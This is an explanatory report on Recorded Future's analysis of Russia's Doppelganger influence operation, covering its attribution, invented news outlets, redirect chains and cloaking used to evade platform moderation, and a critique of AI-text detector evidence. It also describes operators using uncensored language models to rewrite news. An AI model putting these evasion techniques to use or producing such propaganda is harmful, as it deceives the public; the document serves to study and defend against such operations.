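# Recorded Future's analysis of AI-generated content in Russia's Doppelganger operation

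## The Doppelganger network and the December 2023 report

Doppelganger is a covert Russian influence operation that has been running since at least May 2022. Its operators publish pro-Russian and anti-Ukrainian articles on websites that look like ordinary news outlets, then use fake social media accounts to spread links to the articles. Many of the websites impersonate real newspapers. The operators register a web address close to the real one (washingtonpost.pm in place of washingtonpost.com, for example), copy the newspaper's design and post articles that its journalists never wrote. Other sites are invented outlets that pose as independent publications. In *Raising Online Defenses Through Transparency and Collaboration* (August 2023), Guy Rosen described the operation's aim as weakening support for Ukraine. Rosen was chief information security officer of Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram.

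Insikt Group, the threat research division of the security company Recorded Future, published its own analysis, *Obfuscation and AI Content in the Russian Influence Network "Doppelgänger"*, on 5 December 2023. The analysts described how the network disguised its links, and judged that one of its sites was "likely" using generative AI to write articles. That judgment is evidence about Doppelganger only if the site belonged to the network, so it helps to know first what the network is and how investigators identified those behind it.

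### From anonymous clones to named companies

Alaphilippe, Machado and colleagues (2022) at EU DisinfoLab, a non-profit research group, named the operation in their 27 September report, *Doppelganger*. They were following up a story by the German news site T-Online, which had uncovered part of the network. They counted clones of at least 17 media outlets, including Bild, ANSA and The Guardian. The fake articles, videos and polls on these pages portrayed Ukraine as a failed, corrupt and Nazi state, denied the Bucha massacre and warned Europeans that sanctions against Russia would ruin their lives.

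Alaphilippe and colleagues' evidence for a Russian origin was circumstantial. One actor ran the spoofed domains and had bought some of them through a Russian registrar. The fake videos came from computers with Russian settings, and the stories matched Kremlin propaganda. They declined to name a culprit on that basis and wrote that they could not entirely exclude a false flag, in which somebody else imitates a Russian operation.

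Meta published its own findings the same day in *Removing Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior From China and Russia* (Nimmo and Agranovich, 2022), which described over 60 cloned websites and a campaign that mainly targeted Germany, but also France, Italy, Ukraine and the United Kingdom. Meta classed it as coordinated inauthentic behavior (CIB), the company's term for coordinated efforts to manipulate public debate in which fake accounts are central. Building convincing clones in several languages took money and linguistic skill, but the operators promoted them with crude ads and fake accounts, most of which Meta's automated systems had removed before the investigation began. When Meta blocked the operation's domains, the operators tried to set up new ones.

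On 15 December 2022 Meta added a one-sentence update that named two Russian companies: Structura National Technologies, an information technology firm, and Social Design Agency (SDA), a marketing and political consulting firm. EU DisinfoLab had not been able to make this link. Meta did not include its evidence in the update, so outsiders had to take its word.

On 13 June 2023, France publicly accused Russia of a long-running campaign of spoofed websites, including copies of Le Monde, Le Figaro and the French Foreign Ministry's site, as the Alliance for Securing Democracy recorded in *Russia spoofs French media and government websites*. The findings came from VIGINUM, the French agency that deals with foreign digital interference, which had identified more than 350 fake domains aimed at countries around Europe and connected them to the operation that Meta had exposed the year before.

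Within weeks, the Council of the European Union's *Council Decision (CFSP) 2023/1566* (2023) put SDA, Structura and their alleged founder, Ilya Gambashidze, on the EU sanctions list. The decision is dated 28 July, although Insikt Group later dated the sanctions to August 2023. It calls the campaign "RRN", after Recent Reliable News, one of the operation's invented brands, and does not use the name Doppelganger. According to the Council, Russian government or state-affiliated bodies had taken part. The annex lists both companies at what looks like the same Moscow address, Bolshoy Kislovsky lane 1, building 2.

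The United States imposed sanctions on 20 March 2024. The U.S. Treasury Department's *Treasury Sanctions Actors Supporting Kremlin-Directed Malign Influence Efforts* (2024) again named SDA and Gambashidze, along with Structura and Nikolai Tupikin, whom it described as Structura's chief executive and owner. The Council had credited Gambashidze with founding both firms. The Treasury went further than the EU on the chain of command, stating that the campaign ran "at the direction of the Russian Presidential Administration". It also reported that the cloned sites contained working links to the real news sites and even reused their cookie acceptance pages. This release does not use the name Doppelganger either, but the Justice Department's announcement six months later makes the connection explicit by referring to Treasury's March action against "actors involved in Doppelganger".

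The U.S. Justice Department published that announcement, *Justice Department Disrupts Covert Russian Government-Sponsored Foreign Malign Influence Operation*, in September 2024, when it seized 32 internet domains. Prosecutors alleged that SDA, Structura and a third Russian organization, ANO Dialog, had used the domains under the direction of the Presidential Administration, particularly its first deputy chief of staff, Sergei Kiriyenko. Deputy Attorney General Lisa Monaco said that the companies had promoted "AI-generated false narratives" on social media. According to the announcement, the operators had also used AI tools to make some of their paid advertisements.

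These attributions support one another somewhat less than their number suggests. The Treasury's account of what SDA and Structura did follows the Council's almost phrase for phrase, and neither document lays out the underlying evidence. The Justice Department's affidavit, by contrast, draws on the operators' own records, including notes of internal strategy meetings and proposals for projects aimed at Americans. Its claims are still a prosecutor's allegations, but they agree with what Meta had concluded from its own investigation almost two years earlier, and the false-flag possibility that EU DisinfoLab left open in 2022 now looks remote.

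CeMAS (2024), a German research organization, reported in November 2024 that the campaign was continuing despite the countermeasures against it.

### Insikt Group and its three campaigns

Insikt Group's report came out after the EU sanctions and before the American ones. Recorded Future sells threat intelligence, meaning information about hackers, hostile states and other online dangers, to businesses and governments. At the time it counted over 1,700 clients. Insikt Group is the team of analysts and security researchers that produces much of this material, and the company says they have experience in government, law enforcement, the military and intelligence agencies. A firm like this has a commercial interest in threats that sound serious, but Insikt Group published the domains and server addresses it had found, so other researchers could look them up.

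Recorded Future also owns a news outlet, The Record, which covered the findings in *Russia-linked 'Doppelgänger' social media operation rolls on, report says*. The article discloses the ownership and describes the outlet as editorially independent. It repeats Insikt Group's findings without testing them, so it should not count as a second source.

The analysts sorted what they had seen in the autumn of 2023 into three campaigns, one for each target country.

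The campaign aimed at Ukrainians used the old method of impersonating news sites. Recorded Future's analysts found more than 800 social media accounts promoting articles on fake versions of the well-known Ukrainian news sites UNIAN, Obozrevatel and RBC-Ukraine. The fake addresses differed from the real ones mainly in their endings, as in unian.pm and obozrevatel.ltd. The articles claimed that Ukraine's army was failing and that its allies were losing interest. One fake RBC-Ukraine article claimed that the West was destroying President Zelensky and that the United States planned to replace him with a former adviser, Oleksiy Arestovych.

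The operators had built three fictitious outlets for American readers. Warfare Insider was highly critical of the US military; an article dated 20 July 2023 argued that the country was running out of ammunition to defend itself because it was supplying Ukraine. MyPride, despite its name, published articles hostile to LGBTQ+ rights. Election Watch presented itself as a non-partisan "go-to source for everything election-related". It is the only site in the report whose articles Insikt Group attributed to generative AI. The analysts found no significant bias in it, although it occasionally summarized Western news coverage critical of President Biden.

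Of the three German outlets, Besuchszweck ("purpose of visit") wrote about migration and the harm it supposedly did to German society. Grenzezank ("border dispute") was heavily anti-Ukrainian and presented NATO as divided. In mid-November 2023, at least 60 accounts promoted one of its articles, which blamed Ukraine for a German economy "on the verge of a complete collapse". Haüyne Scherben ("haüyne shards", after a mineral) predicted economic decline and blamed it on incompetent politicians and the cost of supporting Ukraine.

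Besides these six, Insikt Group listed about two dozen other domains it found during the investigation. Some were clones of Western newspapers, and others appeared to be additional invented brands.

### Why invent an outlet?

Readers who land on a clone of a news site such as Der Spiegel may believe the article because they trust the real publication. But the resemblance also makes the clone easier to detect. The real publication can search for addresses similar to its own, and it has both a motive and a legal basis for getting the copy taken offline. Part of the Justice Department's case for seizing domains in 2024 was that the clones infringed registered trademarks.

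An invented outlet has no original to compare it with and no impersonated newspaper to complain. Insikt Group thought the operators were likely using such outlets to evade efforts to find impersonators and to build an influence network that would last. If so, the operation had changed since 2022, when Nimmo and Agranovich called it an attempted smash-and-grab rather than a serious effort to occupy the information environment for long. The drawback is that readers have no reason to trust an unfamiliar site such as Grenzezank, and there is little sign that these outlets had any readers. An invented name also doesn't put a site out of legal reach. The U.S. Justice Department also made arguments that don't depend on a trademark: that using American domains for the benefit of sanctioned companies broke sanctions law, and that the payments for them amounted to money laundering.

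Insikt Group presented the invented outlets as an evolution in tactics, but the change from cloning was well under way by December 2023. Recent Reliable News was prominent enough by July for the EU to name the whole campaign after it. According to The Record, VIGINUM's June findings had already covered the creation of new media websites as well as the imitation of old ones. Meta had tied Besuchszweck to Doppelganger in its report for the second quarter of 2023, as Insikt Group acknowledged. The December report added a closer look at a group of invented outlets, most of which researchers had not yet described at length, and evidence that the operators promoted them in the same way as the clones.

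### What "likely" means

Insikt Group was more confident in some of its conclusions than in others. It judged that the Ukrainian campaign was "almost certainly" the work of Doppelganger and that the American and German campaigns were "likely" its work. It also described the use of AI on Election Watch as "likely".

These words are close to technical terms in intelligence work. ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), a directive from the office that oversees the US intelligence agencies, ties each of them to a range of probabilities:

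| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| likely | 55–80% |
| very likely | 80–95% |
| almost certain(ly) | 95–99% |

The directive applies to government agencies, not private companies, and Insikt Group's report does not give percentages for these words or state that it follows this scale. But the report uses the same vocabulary, many of the analysts come from such agencies, and the team still used this wording in Recorded Future's *Threats to the 2025 NATO Summit* (2025). The scale is therefore a reasonable guide to what the analysts meant, but its percentages should not be attributed to them.

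Read this way, "likely" is a fairly modest claim. It means that the analysts thought AI authorship more probable than not, with a 20 to 45 percent chance that they were wrong. The statement that *Doppelganger* used AI to write articles also requires both that Election Watch belonged to the network and that a machine wrote its articles. Insikt Group rated each of these "likely". If the two questions are independent and the American scale applies, the combined probability is roughly 30 to 64 percent. This crude calculation probably understates the case, because the technical evidence connecting Election Watch to the rest of the network was much firmer than the evidence about who or what wrote its articles. Still, the two ratings together don't justify more confidence than "likely".

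In the body of the report, the analysts were mostly careful to treat AI authorship as unconfirmed, introducing its implications with the words "If confirmed". The title, however, presents "AI Content" as a fact. Recorded Future's web summary is also inconsistent, with "likely utilizing generative artificial intelligence" in its opening paragraph and, three paragraphs later, "the use of generative AI" without qualification.

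## How the network hid where its links led

Besides the roughly 800 accounts that promoted the fake Ukrainian news sites, Recorded Future found about 1,200 more that spread Doppelganger's content, for a total of over 2,000. Recorded Future did not name the platform, but the posts it linked to are on X.

All 800 accounts joined in October 2023. Nearly every username was a first name common in the West, such as "jeff" or "donna", followed by a letter and five or six digits. Most of the accounts had few or no followers, so posts on their own pages would have reached almost nobody. Instead, they replied to other people's posts at regular intervals of a few minutes. Insikt Group thought the replies very likely came from "a series of prompts" that the accounts recycled. The analysts did not claim that AI wrote the replies, and operators pasting from a list of stock texts would produce the same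 repetition.

Hardly any real users responded. Views, likes and reshares were negligible, and the platform suspended many of the accounts while the analysts were still investigating.

### From the reply to the article

The links in these replies hid the address of the site they led to. If hundreds of accounts post links to electionwatch[.]live, a platform can stop them all by blocking that one address. (The square brackets here and below keep the addresses from working as links.) The operators routed the links through two other websites, so that the platform saw only the address of the first. If they lost that one, they could easily replace it without rebuilding the site that held the articles.

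Insikt Group's sample path to Election Watch began at theearthangelconnection[.]com, the first-stage site. Social media platforms usually build a link's preview from a title and picture specified in the linked page's code. The first-stage site supplied both, so the post looked like a link to a news story. The picture often came from telegra[.]ph, a publishing tool with no connection to the fake outlet. The first-stage site then forwarded anyone who clicked the link.

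The visitor's browser next loaded the second-stage site, jimjamfit[.]com. Sites at this stage ran a script that the operators had scrambled to hide what it did. The analysts unscrambled it and found that it contacted a tracking server at ggspace[.]space and sent what was probably a campaign ID, a label for the promotion. The script also read settings stored in the visitor's browser. It then built a new request that recorded where the visitor had come from and when, and used it to send the visitor to the article at electionwatch[.]live.

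The analysts found the same two-step pattern for every site they attributed to Doppelganger in the report. They published sample paths for the six invented outlets and, separately, a list of campaign IDs recovered from the second-stage scripts:

| Outlet | First-stage site | Second-stage site | Campaign ID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Election Watch | theearthangelconnection[.]com | jimjamfit[.]com | US-11-11_electionwatch |
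| MyPride | unknown | buymeagradient[.]com | US-19-10_mypride |
| Warfare Insider | lsfiry[.]gmailster[.]com | buymeagradient[.]com | US-19-10_warfareinsider |
| Besuchszweck | zipplei[.]com, risebedutt07[.]club | alfonrust[.]com, bookingyatri[.]com | DE-04-11_besuchszwec |
| Grenzezank | taigamebaisung[.]com | 711ggr[.]com | DE-31-10_grenzezank |
| Haüyne Scherben | only-best-kred119[.]buzz | fastnep[.]com | none listed |

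An ID consists of a country code, a day and month, and the name of the target site. US-11-11_electionwatch, for example, stands for an American audience, 11 November and Election Watch. In at least two cases, the date seems to be the day of the promotion. On 11 November, according to Recorded Future's data, accounts made more than 30 attempts to promote an Election Watch article about delays to humanitarian aid in the Middle East. The Warfare Insider ID is dated 19 October, when at least 74 posts used gmailster[.]com, the first-stage domain in that outlet's path.

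### Software made for advertisers

The tracking server's login page was identical to pages that other researchers had flagged as belonging to Keitaro, a commercial program. Confiant's *Tracking Software Weaponized by Criminals* describes Keitaro as an advertising performance tracker that can route visitors according to their device, location, IP address and the page they came from. Honest advertisers can use such a program to learn which ads bring in customers, but criminals also use it. Infoblox, a network security company that studied this abuse with Confiant, explains that many criminals see no reason to build their own system when they can use a highly sophisticated one that somebody else developed.

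Doppelganger's operators had used Keitaro since the operation's first months. Qurium's *Under the hood of a Doppelgänger*, the technical companion to EU DisinfoLab's 2022 report, explains how the Swedish non-profit, which specializes in digital forensics, recognized it. The cloned news sites placed unusual cookies in the investigators' browser, and one server held a file called kclient.php, which they also found in Keitaro's public code. They decoded hundreds of the cookies and saw that the campaign numbers inside rose with the dates of the article files, so the operators were apparently tracking every fake article as a separate campaign. Qurium suggested that the operators needed to report their success to a supervisor or client, which fits the later finding that hired companies ran the operation.

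Redirects could also send visitors to different pages depending on their country. Qurium's investigators could load a fake German article only from a German IP address. Requests from anywhere else returned the text of "Old Sultan", a fairy tale collected by the Brothers Grimm, so a moderator checking the link from another country would have found nothing objectionable. Alaphilippe and colleagues wrote that Keitaro enabled these features in at least part of the campaign.

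Besides Keitaro, Doppelganger used another ready-made product, a commercial cloaking service formerly called Redirect.pro. Qurium's *When Kehr meets VexTrio* found that the service helped the operation's links get past both automatic and human moderation on Facebook, and that Bitcoin scammers used it too. The German newsroom CORRECTIV used Qurium's analysis to trace the whole chain in *Inside Doppelganger* (2024), and found that the operation relied partly on German and other European companies.

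The network hid its links with forwarding pages, scrambled scripts and rules about who sees which page. These are ordinary web engineering and don't require AI. The operators could get much of what they needed ready-made, although Insikt Group called the techniques "advanced" and took them as a sign of sophistication. The operators also needed a constant supply of new domains and the patience to keep replacing them.

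### What ties the sites to Doppelganger

The redirects let investigators connect sites that looked unrelated. Insikt Group reported that all the second-stage sites shared one IP address, 206.71.148[.]217, which belonged to a hosting company in the United Kingdom. URLscan.io, a public service that loads web pages and records which servers they contact, had logged traffic between this address and domains that researchers already attributed to Doppelganger. These domains included Recent Reliable News and clones of Fox News, Le Point and The Washington Post.

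The sites at this IP address were probably connected, because they all did the same unusual job, and some led to clones while others led to the invented outlets. The shared address alone would be weaker evidence, since a hosting company may put unrelated customers on one machine.

The campaign IDs are at least as persuasive. Insikt Group recovered twelve, all with the same naming scheme. Seven were for clones of outlets such as Fox News, Le Parisien and UNIAN, and five were for invented outlets. An unrelated operator might happen to rent space on the same server as Doppelganger, but would be very unlikely to have its articles in the same tracking system under the same kind of label.

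Many of the accounts promoting the German outlets Besuchszweck, Grenzezank or Haüyne Scherben in mid-November 2023 also promoted known Doppelganger clones of Der Spiegel and Welt. This is further evidence of a connection to Doppelganger, though slightly weaker, since whoever controls fake accounts can hire them out to several customers.

Meta's earlier attribution of Besuchszweck mattered because it came from outside Insikt Group's investigation. The two companies' lists of redirect domains also overlap. Meta's *Adversarial Threat Report* (2023), updated on 30 November, five days before Insikt Group published, includes at least six of the intermediate domains in Insikt Group's report. Among them are 711ggr[.]com, which led to Grenzezank, and risebedutt07[.]club and bookingyatri[.]com, which were on the redirect path to Besuchszweck. This agreement is significant because Meta could observe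 the operators' accounts from the inside, which Insikt Group could not.

Other clues would prove little by themselves. Besuchszweck, MyPride and Warfare Insider were in the same subnet, a block of 256 neighboring IP addresses. Hosting companies rent the addresses in such a block to many customers, so sharing a subnet means little, though MyPride and Warfare Insider also used the same two addresses. Haüyne Scherben shared neither the subnet nor those addresses, but its domain and Warfare Insider's were registered on the same day. The use of Keitaro is also weak evidence, because many others use it. So is the choice of Russian hosting companies for the first-stage sites, because some of these companies also served criminals who spread password-stealing software.

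Election Watch was outside the subnet, but the redirect chain and campaign ID tie it to Doppelganger. A further clue is that Election Watch, an English-language site, had the same German subheading for "Related news" as Besuchszweck. Insikt Group thought the operators might have reused parts of one website in another.

However, the report's appendices, which list first- and second-stage domains with their IP addresses, omit both intermediate sites in Election Watch's path, as does Meta's November update. Readers can see that jimjamfit[.]com led to Election Watch, but the only evidence that this site was at the shared IP address is the analysts' general statement that all the second-stage sites were. The campaign ID makes up for much of this missing evidence, and "likely" seems a fair, perhaps cautious, rating of whether Election Watch belonged to the network.

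### Blocking and its effects

The operators had been hiding where their links led for a year, and the two-stage chain was their latest method. Meta divided their use of domains into four phases. From June to mid-September 2022, they usually posted direct links to the cloned sites. Shortly after Meta first blocked those sites, they began registering backup domains that forwarded visitors to the clones. The names of these domains grew less convincing as the blocking continued, going from tonline[.]life to t-onlinr[.]life and then t-onlinl[.]life. In late October they switched to pages under tilda[.]ws. From the end of the year they used domains that had probably belonged to other people and whose names had nothing to do with news, such as powerwasher-reviews[.]com. A link typically passed through more than one of these domains before it reached the fake article.

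Meta concluded that its blocking had forced the change. Meta has an interest in crediting its own defenses, but the timing supports its conclusion. Blocking was probably not the only reason, because redirects also let the operators show different pages to visitors in different countries, as Qurium had seen in 2022.

Franklin, Hundley and colleagues (2024) pointed out in *Adversarial Threat Report*, Meta's report for the first quarter of that year, that the new links, which used random strings of words, were more obviously fake than near-copies of newspapers' addresses. A reader who might have trusted spiegel[.]ltd has less reason to click on a link to an unknown site about power washers. According to Meta, the operators had stopped trying to share any links on its apps by April 2024, but they still tried to run ads there. Some of these ads split up words with stray punctuation ("U. kr. ai.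 n. e") or invisible characters to get past automated checks, which made the text barely legible.

Franklin and colleagues noted, however, that the operators kept adding articles to the websites, which suggested that visitors might still be arriving from elsewhere. X was one such place. OpenAI's case study *Operation "Doppelganger"* (2024) describes accounts on X that typically made only one or two posts each. The posts usually carried an apparently random link, such as solarpanelfor[.]sale, that redirected to known Doppelganger sites. OpenAI found its models' text in the comments beside these links, but the links themselves did not appear to come from its models.

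The sites also restricted their pages by country to keep out moderators and researchers. The operators seem to have made a mistake in doing so, because some articles in English, German and Polish opened only for visitors with a French IP address, which shut out the intended readers. For example, one German-language post led to the German edition of Recent Reliable News, which a reader in Germany could not have opened on 20 May 2024 without disguising their location.

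Redirects later reappeared on Meta's apps on a small scale. Meta's *Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) describes Doppelganger's main campaign there as a large volume of ads that, since late 2024, have consisted of images and short texts without links to other websites. But Meta also removed a separate network of 10 Facebook accounts, 7 Pages and 4 Instagram accounts that it linked to SDA. This network promoted news brands with names like "Pulse NWS Media" and "Pulse Media UA" to audiences in the EU and Ukraine, and about 1,300 accounts followed at least one of its Pages. Its ads sent people through newspace[.]today to two sites posing as local media, eu-hot-news[.]com and ua-hot-news[.]com, and the operators again restricted access by country.

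Meta called these methods hallmarks of earlier Doppelganger efforts. Scammers also use redirects and country restrictions, so the resemblance alone would not identify SDA, and Meta did not publish the rest of its evidence for the link. Meta also reported similar redirects in the work of ANO Dialog, the third organization the U.S. Justice Department named in 2024. DomainTools' *Doppelgänger / RRN Disinformation Infrastructure Ecosystem 2026* (2026) still lists redirect and tracking domains among the network's working parts outside Meta's apps, supporting the cloned newspapers and invented outlets.

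## Recorded Future's evidence that articles were written by AI

Insikt Group judged that Election Watch was "likely" using generative AI, but did not make the same judgment about the other five invented outlets or the clones of Ukrainian news sites. The evidence takes up one paragraph and one screenshot in a 30-page report.

ZeroGPT, a free online AI-text detector, flagged many Election Watch articles as partly or almost entirely machine-written. It rated "Futile Efforts", an article about delayed aid to the Middle East, 66.06% AI-generated. Reading the articles themselves, Recorded Future's analysts noticed titles that gave no context, heavy use of "moreover" and "furthermore", and final paragraphs that began "In conclusion". They thought the site's lack of a strong slant might also reflect the lack of personality and opinion in AI writing.

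The analysts conceded that AI detectors "remain relatively unreliable", but gave their own reading of the articles as the reason to believe the result. They thought that, if the finding was confirmed, the operators could publish in many languages with few or no human writers.

### What the 66 percent means

Insikt Group's caption treats ZeroGPT's score of 66.06% as the share of the article's text that was AI-generated, or about two thirds. *ZeroGPT AI Content Detector Review*, published by GPTZero, a competitor with a similar name, describes the figure the same way. But Pratama (2025), in *The accuracy-bias trade-offs in AI text detection tools*, describes the percentages from ZeroGPT and two other detectors as likelihoods, which would make 66.06% a two-in-three chance that AI wrote the article. People who test these tools therefore disagree about what the number means. GPTZero's own score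 is a probability rather than a share of the text, as *Estimating the Prevalence of Generative AI Use in Medical School Application Essays* explains, so scores from the two products aren't comparable.

It is also unclear what score counts as a flag. Pratama found that ZeroGPT labeled some human-written abstracts as AI-generated at scores below 30%, whereas other tools typically use a cutoff of 50%. *On the Detectability of ChatGPT Content* (2023) lists nine possible ZeroGPT verdicts, several of them for texts that might be part human and part AI. Insikt Group published one score but did not state how many articles it had checked, how many ZeroGPT had flagged or which verdicts it counted as flags.

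### How often detectors are wrong

The test closest in time to Insikt Group's work is in *On the Detectability of ChatGPT Content*, which reports how ZeroGPT performed on research abstracts in 2023. Pratama ran a similar test on 72 abstracts from before ChatGPT's release and 144 that newer models had written from the titles alone. *AI Text Detectors and the Misclassification of Slightly Polished Arabic Text* (2025) reports a result for Arabic articles.

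Researchers have also tested other detectors on news articles. *Echoes of Automation* (2025) tested several on about 17,000 Washington Post articles from 2012 to 2017, before the public release of GPT models. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) tested Pangram and GPTZero on 200 human-written texts, 50 of them news articles.

| Detector | Human-written texts | Wrongly flagged | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZeroGPT | Computer science and physics abstracts | about 0% | *On the Detectability of ChatGPT Content* |
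| ZeroGPT | Humanities and social science abstracts | about 5% | *On the Detectability of ChatGPT Content* |
| ZeroGPT | Abstracts from nine journals | 16.67% | Pratama |
| ZeroGPT | Arabic articles | 38% | *AI Text Detectors and the Misclassification of Slightly Polished Arabic Text* |
| Fast-DetectGPT | Washington Post articles | 2.97% | *Echoes of Automation* |
| GPTZero | Washington Post articles | 0.12% | *Echoes of Automation* |
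| Binoculars | Washington Post articles | 0.04% | *Echoes of Automation* |
| Pangram and GPTZero | 200 texts of four kinds | 0% | *Synthetic Sources?* |

ZeroGPT's error rate evidently depends heavily on the kind of text, and none of the results here are for English-language news. In Pratama's test it failed to identify about 45% of the AI-generated abstracts, and the 2023 researchers also noticed that it tended to classify ChatGPT's writing as human. One would therefore expect mixed results from ZeroGPT even if AI had written every article on a site.

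The better detectors can also be wrong. A detector that makes no errors on 200 texts could still have a true error rate of up to about 1.5%. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) ran GPTZero on 500 newspaper articles that Pangram had labeled AI-generated, and GPTZero classed 108 of them as human-written.

Insikt Group's "many articles" included some that ZeroGPT had flagged only in part, and such partial results deserve particular caution. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) reports that GPTZero and Pangram rarely gave an outright "AI" label to essays from before ChatGPT. When the researchers also counted "mixed" labels as AI use and accepted less confident results, GPTZero's false positives rose roughly tenfold.

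### A search across 100 articles

Suppose people wrote all 100 articles on a site, and ZeroGPT makes mistakes as often as it did in Pratama's test, with each mistake independent of the others. ZeroGPT would then flag about 17 articles as AI-written, and an analyst could truthfully report that it had flagged many. Someone who checked only 20 of the articles would have a 97% chance of finding at least one flagged, which they could put in a screenshot.

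If AI had written all 100 articles, the same test results imply that the detector would flag about 55. Interpreting the flags therefore requires knowing the share of articles flagged, which Insikt Group did not give. False positives would be almost no problem with a detector as accurate as GPTZero was on the Washington Post articles, because it would have an 89% chance of flagging none of 100 human-written articles.

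The detector's mistakes are probably not independent, because articles on one site tend to share a style. If that style triggers the detector, it will do so repeatedly, so even 55 flags could be misleading. Insikt Group could have checked for this by running ZeroGPT on the other five outlets. If the tool had flagged half of Election Watch's articles and almost none of Warfare Insider's, false positives would be a poor explanation, but the report contains no detector results for those sites. By comparison, *Estimating the Prevalence of Generative AI Use in Medical School Application Essays* tested GPTZero on control texts before using it on real applications.

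### How much the manual review adds

People vary in how well they recognize AI writing. *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks* (2025) reports that such users detect it accurately. The detection guide in that study lists words and phrases that AI overuses, and its advice for passing as human includes not summarizing the article in the conclusion. Insikt Group's markers are similar. In *Ability of AI detection tools and humans to accurately identify different forms*, however, the raters did badly. Of 30 human-written texts, they judged 13 to be AI-written and 12 to be a mixture of human and AI writing. Insikt Group's analysts may well have been better, but they did not say who read the articles, how many they read or whether they already knew ZeroGPT's results.

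Recorded Future's best clue of AI writing seems to be the phrase "in conclusion". Reporters seldom end a news story that way, while chatbots in 2023 often ended short essays with it. The analysts linked to archived searches of Election Watch for this phrase, "moreover" and "furthermore", so readers can look at the examples. But they gave no counts and no comparison with the other outlets.

The bare titles are weaker evidence, because web addresses on MyPride end in equally uninformative phrases, such as "sad-surprise" and "why-not-try", and Insikt Group did not attribute that site's articles to AI. One Election Watch address ends in "another-woke-initiatives". A language model writing in English would be unlikely to make that grammatical mistake, so the phrase probably came from a person or a poor translation. The word "woke" is also an odd choice for a site without a slant.

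A neutral tone is weak evidence of whether AI wrote an article. Language models can write slanted articles when asked, and Insikt Group suggested that Election Watch was likely presenting itself as balanced to gain credibility, which would also explain the neutrality.

The manual review is also less independent of ZeroGPT than it looks. An AI-text detector analyzes only the wording, so the stock phrases the analysts noticed may also have raised ZeroGPT's scores.

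### Other ways to get the same text

People may have written the articles to a formula. Leaked SDA files, which journalists obtained in 2024, describe writers and editors who helped turn the company's messages into content. Someone who learned English by writing school essays might use "moreover" and "in conclusion" out of habit.

Machine translation is another possible explanation. The Russian phrase *krome togo* can be translated as either "moreover" or "furthermore", and a translated article would keep the structure of the original. Pratama did not test machine-translated text, so his error rates don't show how ZeroGPT would have scored it.

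The operators may also have used AI to polish human drafts. Some detectors often flag such text. In *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026), Pangram flagged 64–80% of lightly AI-edited abstracts and GPTZero 38–49%. ZeroGPT seems less sensitive to AI editing. When Pratama had AI models improve the readability of human-written abstracts, ZeroGPT scored more than half of the results at zero and three quarters below about 41%. A score of 66.06% would be high for a polished human draft, though some of the abstracts scored higher.

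The best explanation is that somebody gave real news stories to a chatbot and asked it to rewrite them. That would fit the site's occasional summaries of Western coverage and explain the articles' even tone, stock transitions and tidy endings. A person could have added the clumsy titles. This would count as generative AI as Insikt Group uses the term, and "likely" is a reasonable rating. The evidence is too limited to show how many articles the operators produced this way or how much they edited them.

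The recycled "prompts" behind the social media replies are not further evidence of AI, although the word may have made readers think of ChatGPT. If anything, the repetition suggests that AI didn't write the replies, because a language model can easily reword each one. OpenAI's account records from 2024 are far better evidence about Doppelganger's comments.

### Insikt Group's later reports

In February 2024 Brian Liston, an analyst at Recorded Future, presented the research in a webinar. EU DisinfoLab (2024) summarized his talk as covering "at least partial adoption of generative AI". The summary dropped the word "likely" without mentioning any new evidence.

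Nine months later, Recorded Future published *“Operation Undercut” Shows Multifaceted Nature of SDA's Influence Operations* (2024). Insikt Group attributed Operation Undercut to SDA but considered it likely separate from Doppelganger. Its accounts posted videos and images directly, with no hidden links, and did not share Doppelganger's websites. In a sample of 400 accounts, the analysts found 1,190 videos with 233 different scripts. Many had AI-generated voiceovers in languages including English, German, French and Polish, likely made with several commercial services, including ElevenLabs. Human narrators usually had a noticeable Russian accent in English, which may be one reason the operators used synthetic voices. These findings show that SDA was willing to use generative AI, but they concern speech in another operation and don't confirm who wrote Election Watch.

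The Undercut report also ends with a note that the company's likelihood terms are consistent with ODNI's *Analytic Standards*. This makes it more plausible that the analysts already used "likely" in that sense in December 2023.

Recorded Future's Insikt Group returned to Doppelganger in *Stimmen aus Moskau* (2025), published before Germany's federal election. The analysts described seven new German-language news brands, including Kriminal Radar ("crime radar") and Tageswirtschaft ("daily economy"), and noted that the operation still used the link-hiding methods from the 2023 report. They attributed AI voice cloning to Operation Overload, another pro-Russian campaign, and likely AI-written articles to a network called CopyCop, but did not attribute any of Doppelganger's new content to AI. This doesn't mean that Doppelganger had stopped using AI, or that the analysts had withdrawn the Election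 Watch finding, but they were clearly looking for AI in Russian operations by then.

Recorded Future's evidence of AI use is much stronger for CopyCop than for Doppelganger. *CopyCop Deepens Its Playbook with New Websites and Targets* (2025) describes CopyCop as a network of fake news sites very likely run by John Mark Dougan, an American living in Moscow, with support from Russian military intelligence. Its operators had accidentally published comments generated by the language model along with the articles. One article ended with a note about what "this rewrite aims to provide". Another included an apparent reply to the operator that gave January 2023 as the model's knowledge cutoff, the date after which it had no training data.

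Dougan also talked about the work at a roundtable in Moscow in January 2025, where he complained about the Western bias of existing models and mentioned an "uncensored" version of Llama, Meta's family of freely downloadable models. A television interview showed a script on his screen that called Ollama, a program for running language models on one's own computer. The analysts found a login page for a similar tool on a server linked to him. Based on all this evidence, they judged it "almost certain" that CopyCop used language models to rewrite news.

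Recorded Future's Insikt Group was less sure which models CopyCop used. From Dougan's description and the stated cutoff, it narrowed the choice to a small Llama 3 model, then picked the two most popular uncensored versions, dolphin-2.9-llama3-8b and Llama-3-8B-Lexi-Uncensored. It calls both "likely" in its key findings but later suggests only that CopyCop is "potentially" using one of them. For Election Watch, Insikt Group reported no leftover model text, no statement by an operator and no server for running a model.

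## What OpenAI and Meta saw in their own data

Recorded Future's analysts could read Election Watch's articles, watch the public posts that promoted them and trace the servers behind the links, but they could not see whether anyone had asked a chatbot to write the text. OpenAI can see this when someone uses its own chatbot. Its investigators can compare the text a model wrote for an account with what later appears online, and a match is much better evidence than stock phrases or a ZeroGPT score.

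OpenAI's records cover only its own models, so they would not show whether an operator used another company's chatbot or ran a free model on their own computer. OpenAI also does not always know how people distribute what its models produce, according to its *Disrupting deceptive uses of AI by covert influence operations* (2024).

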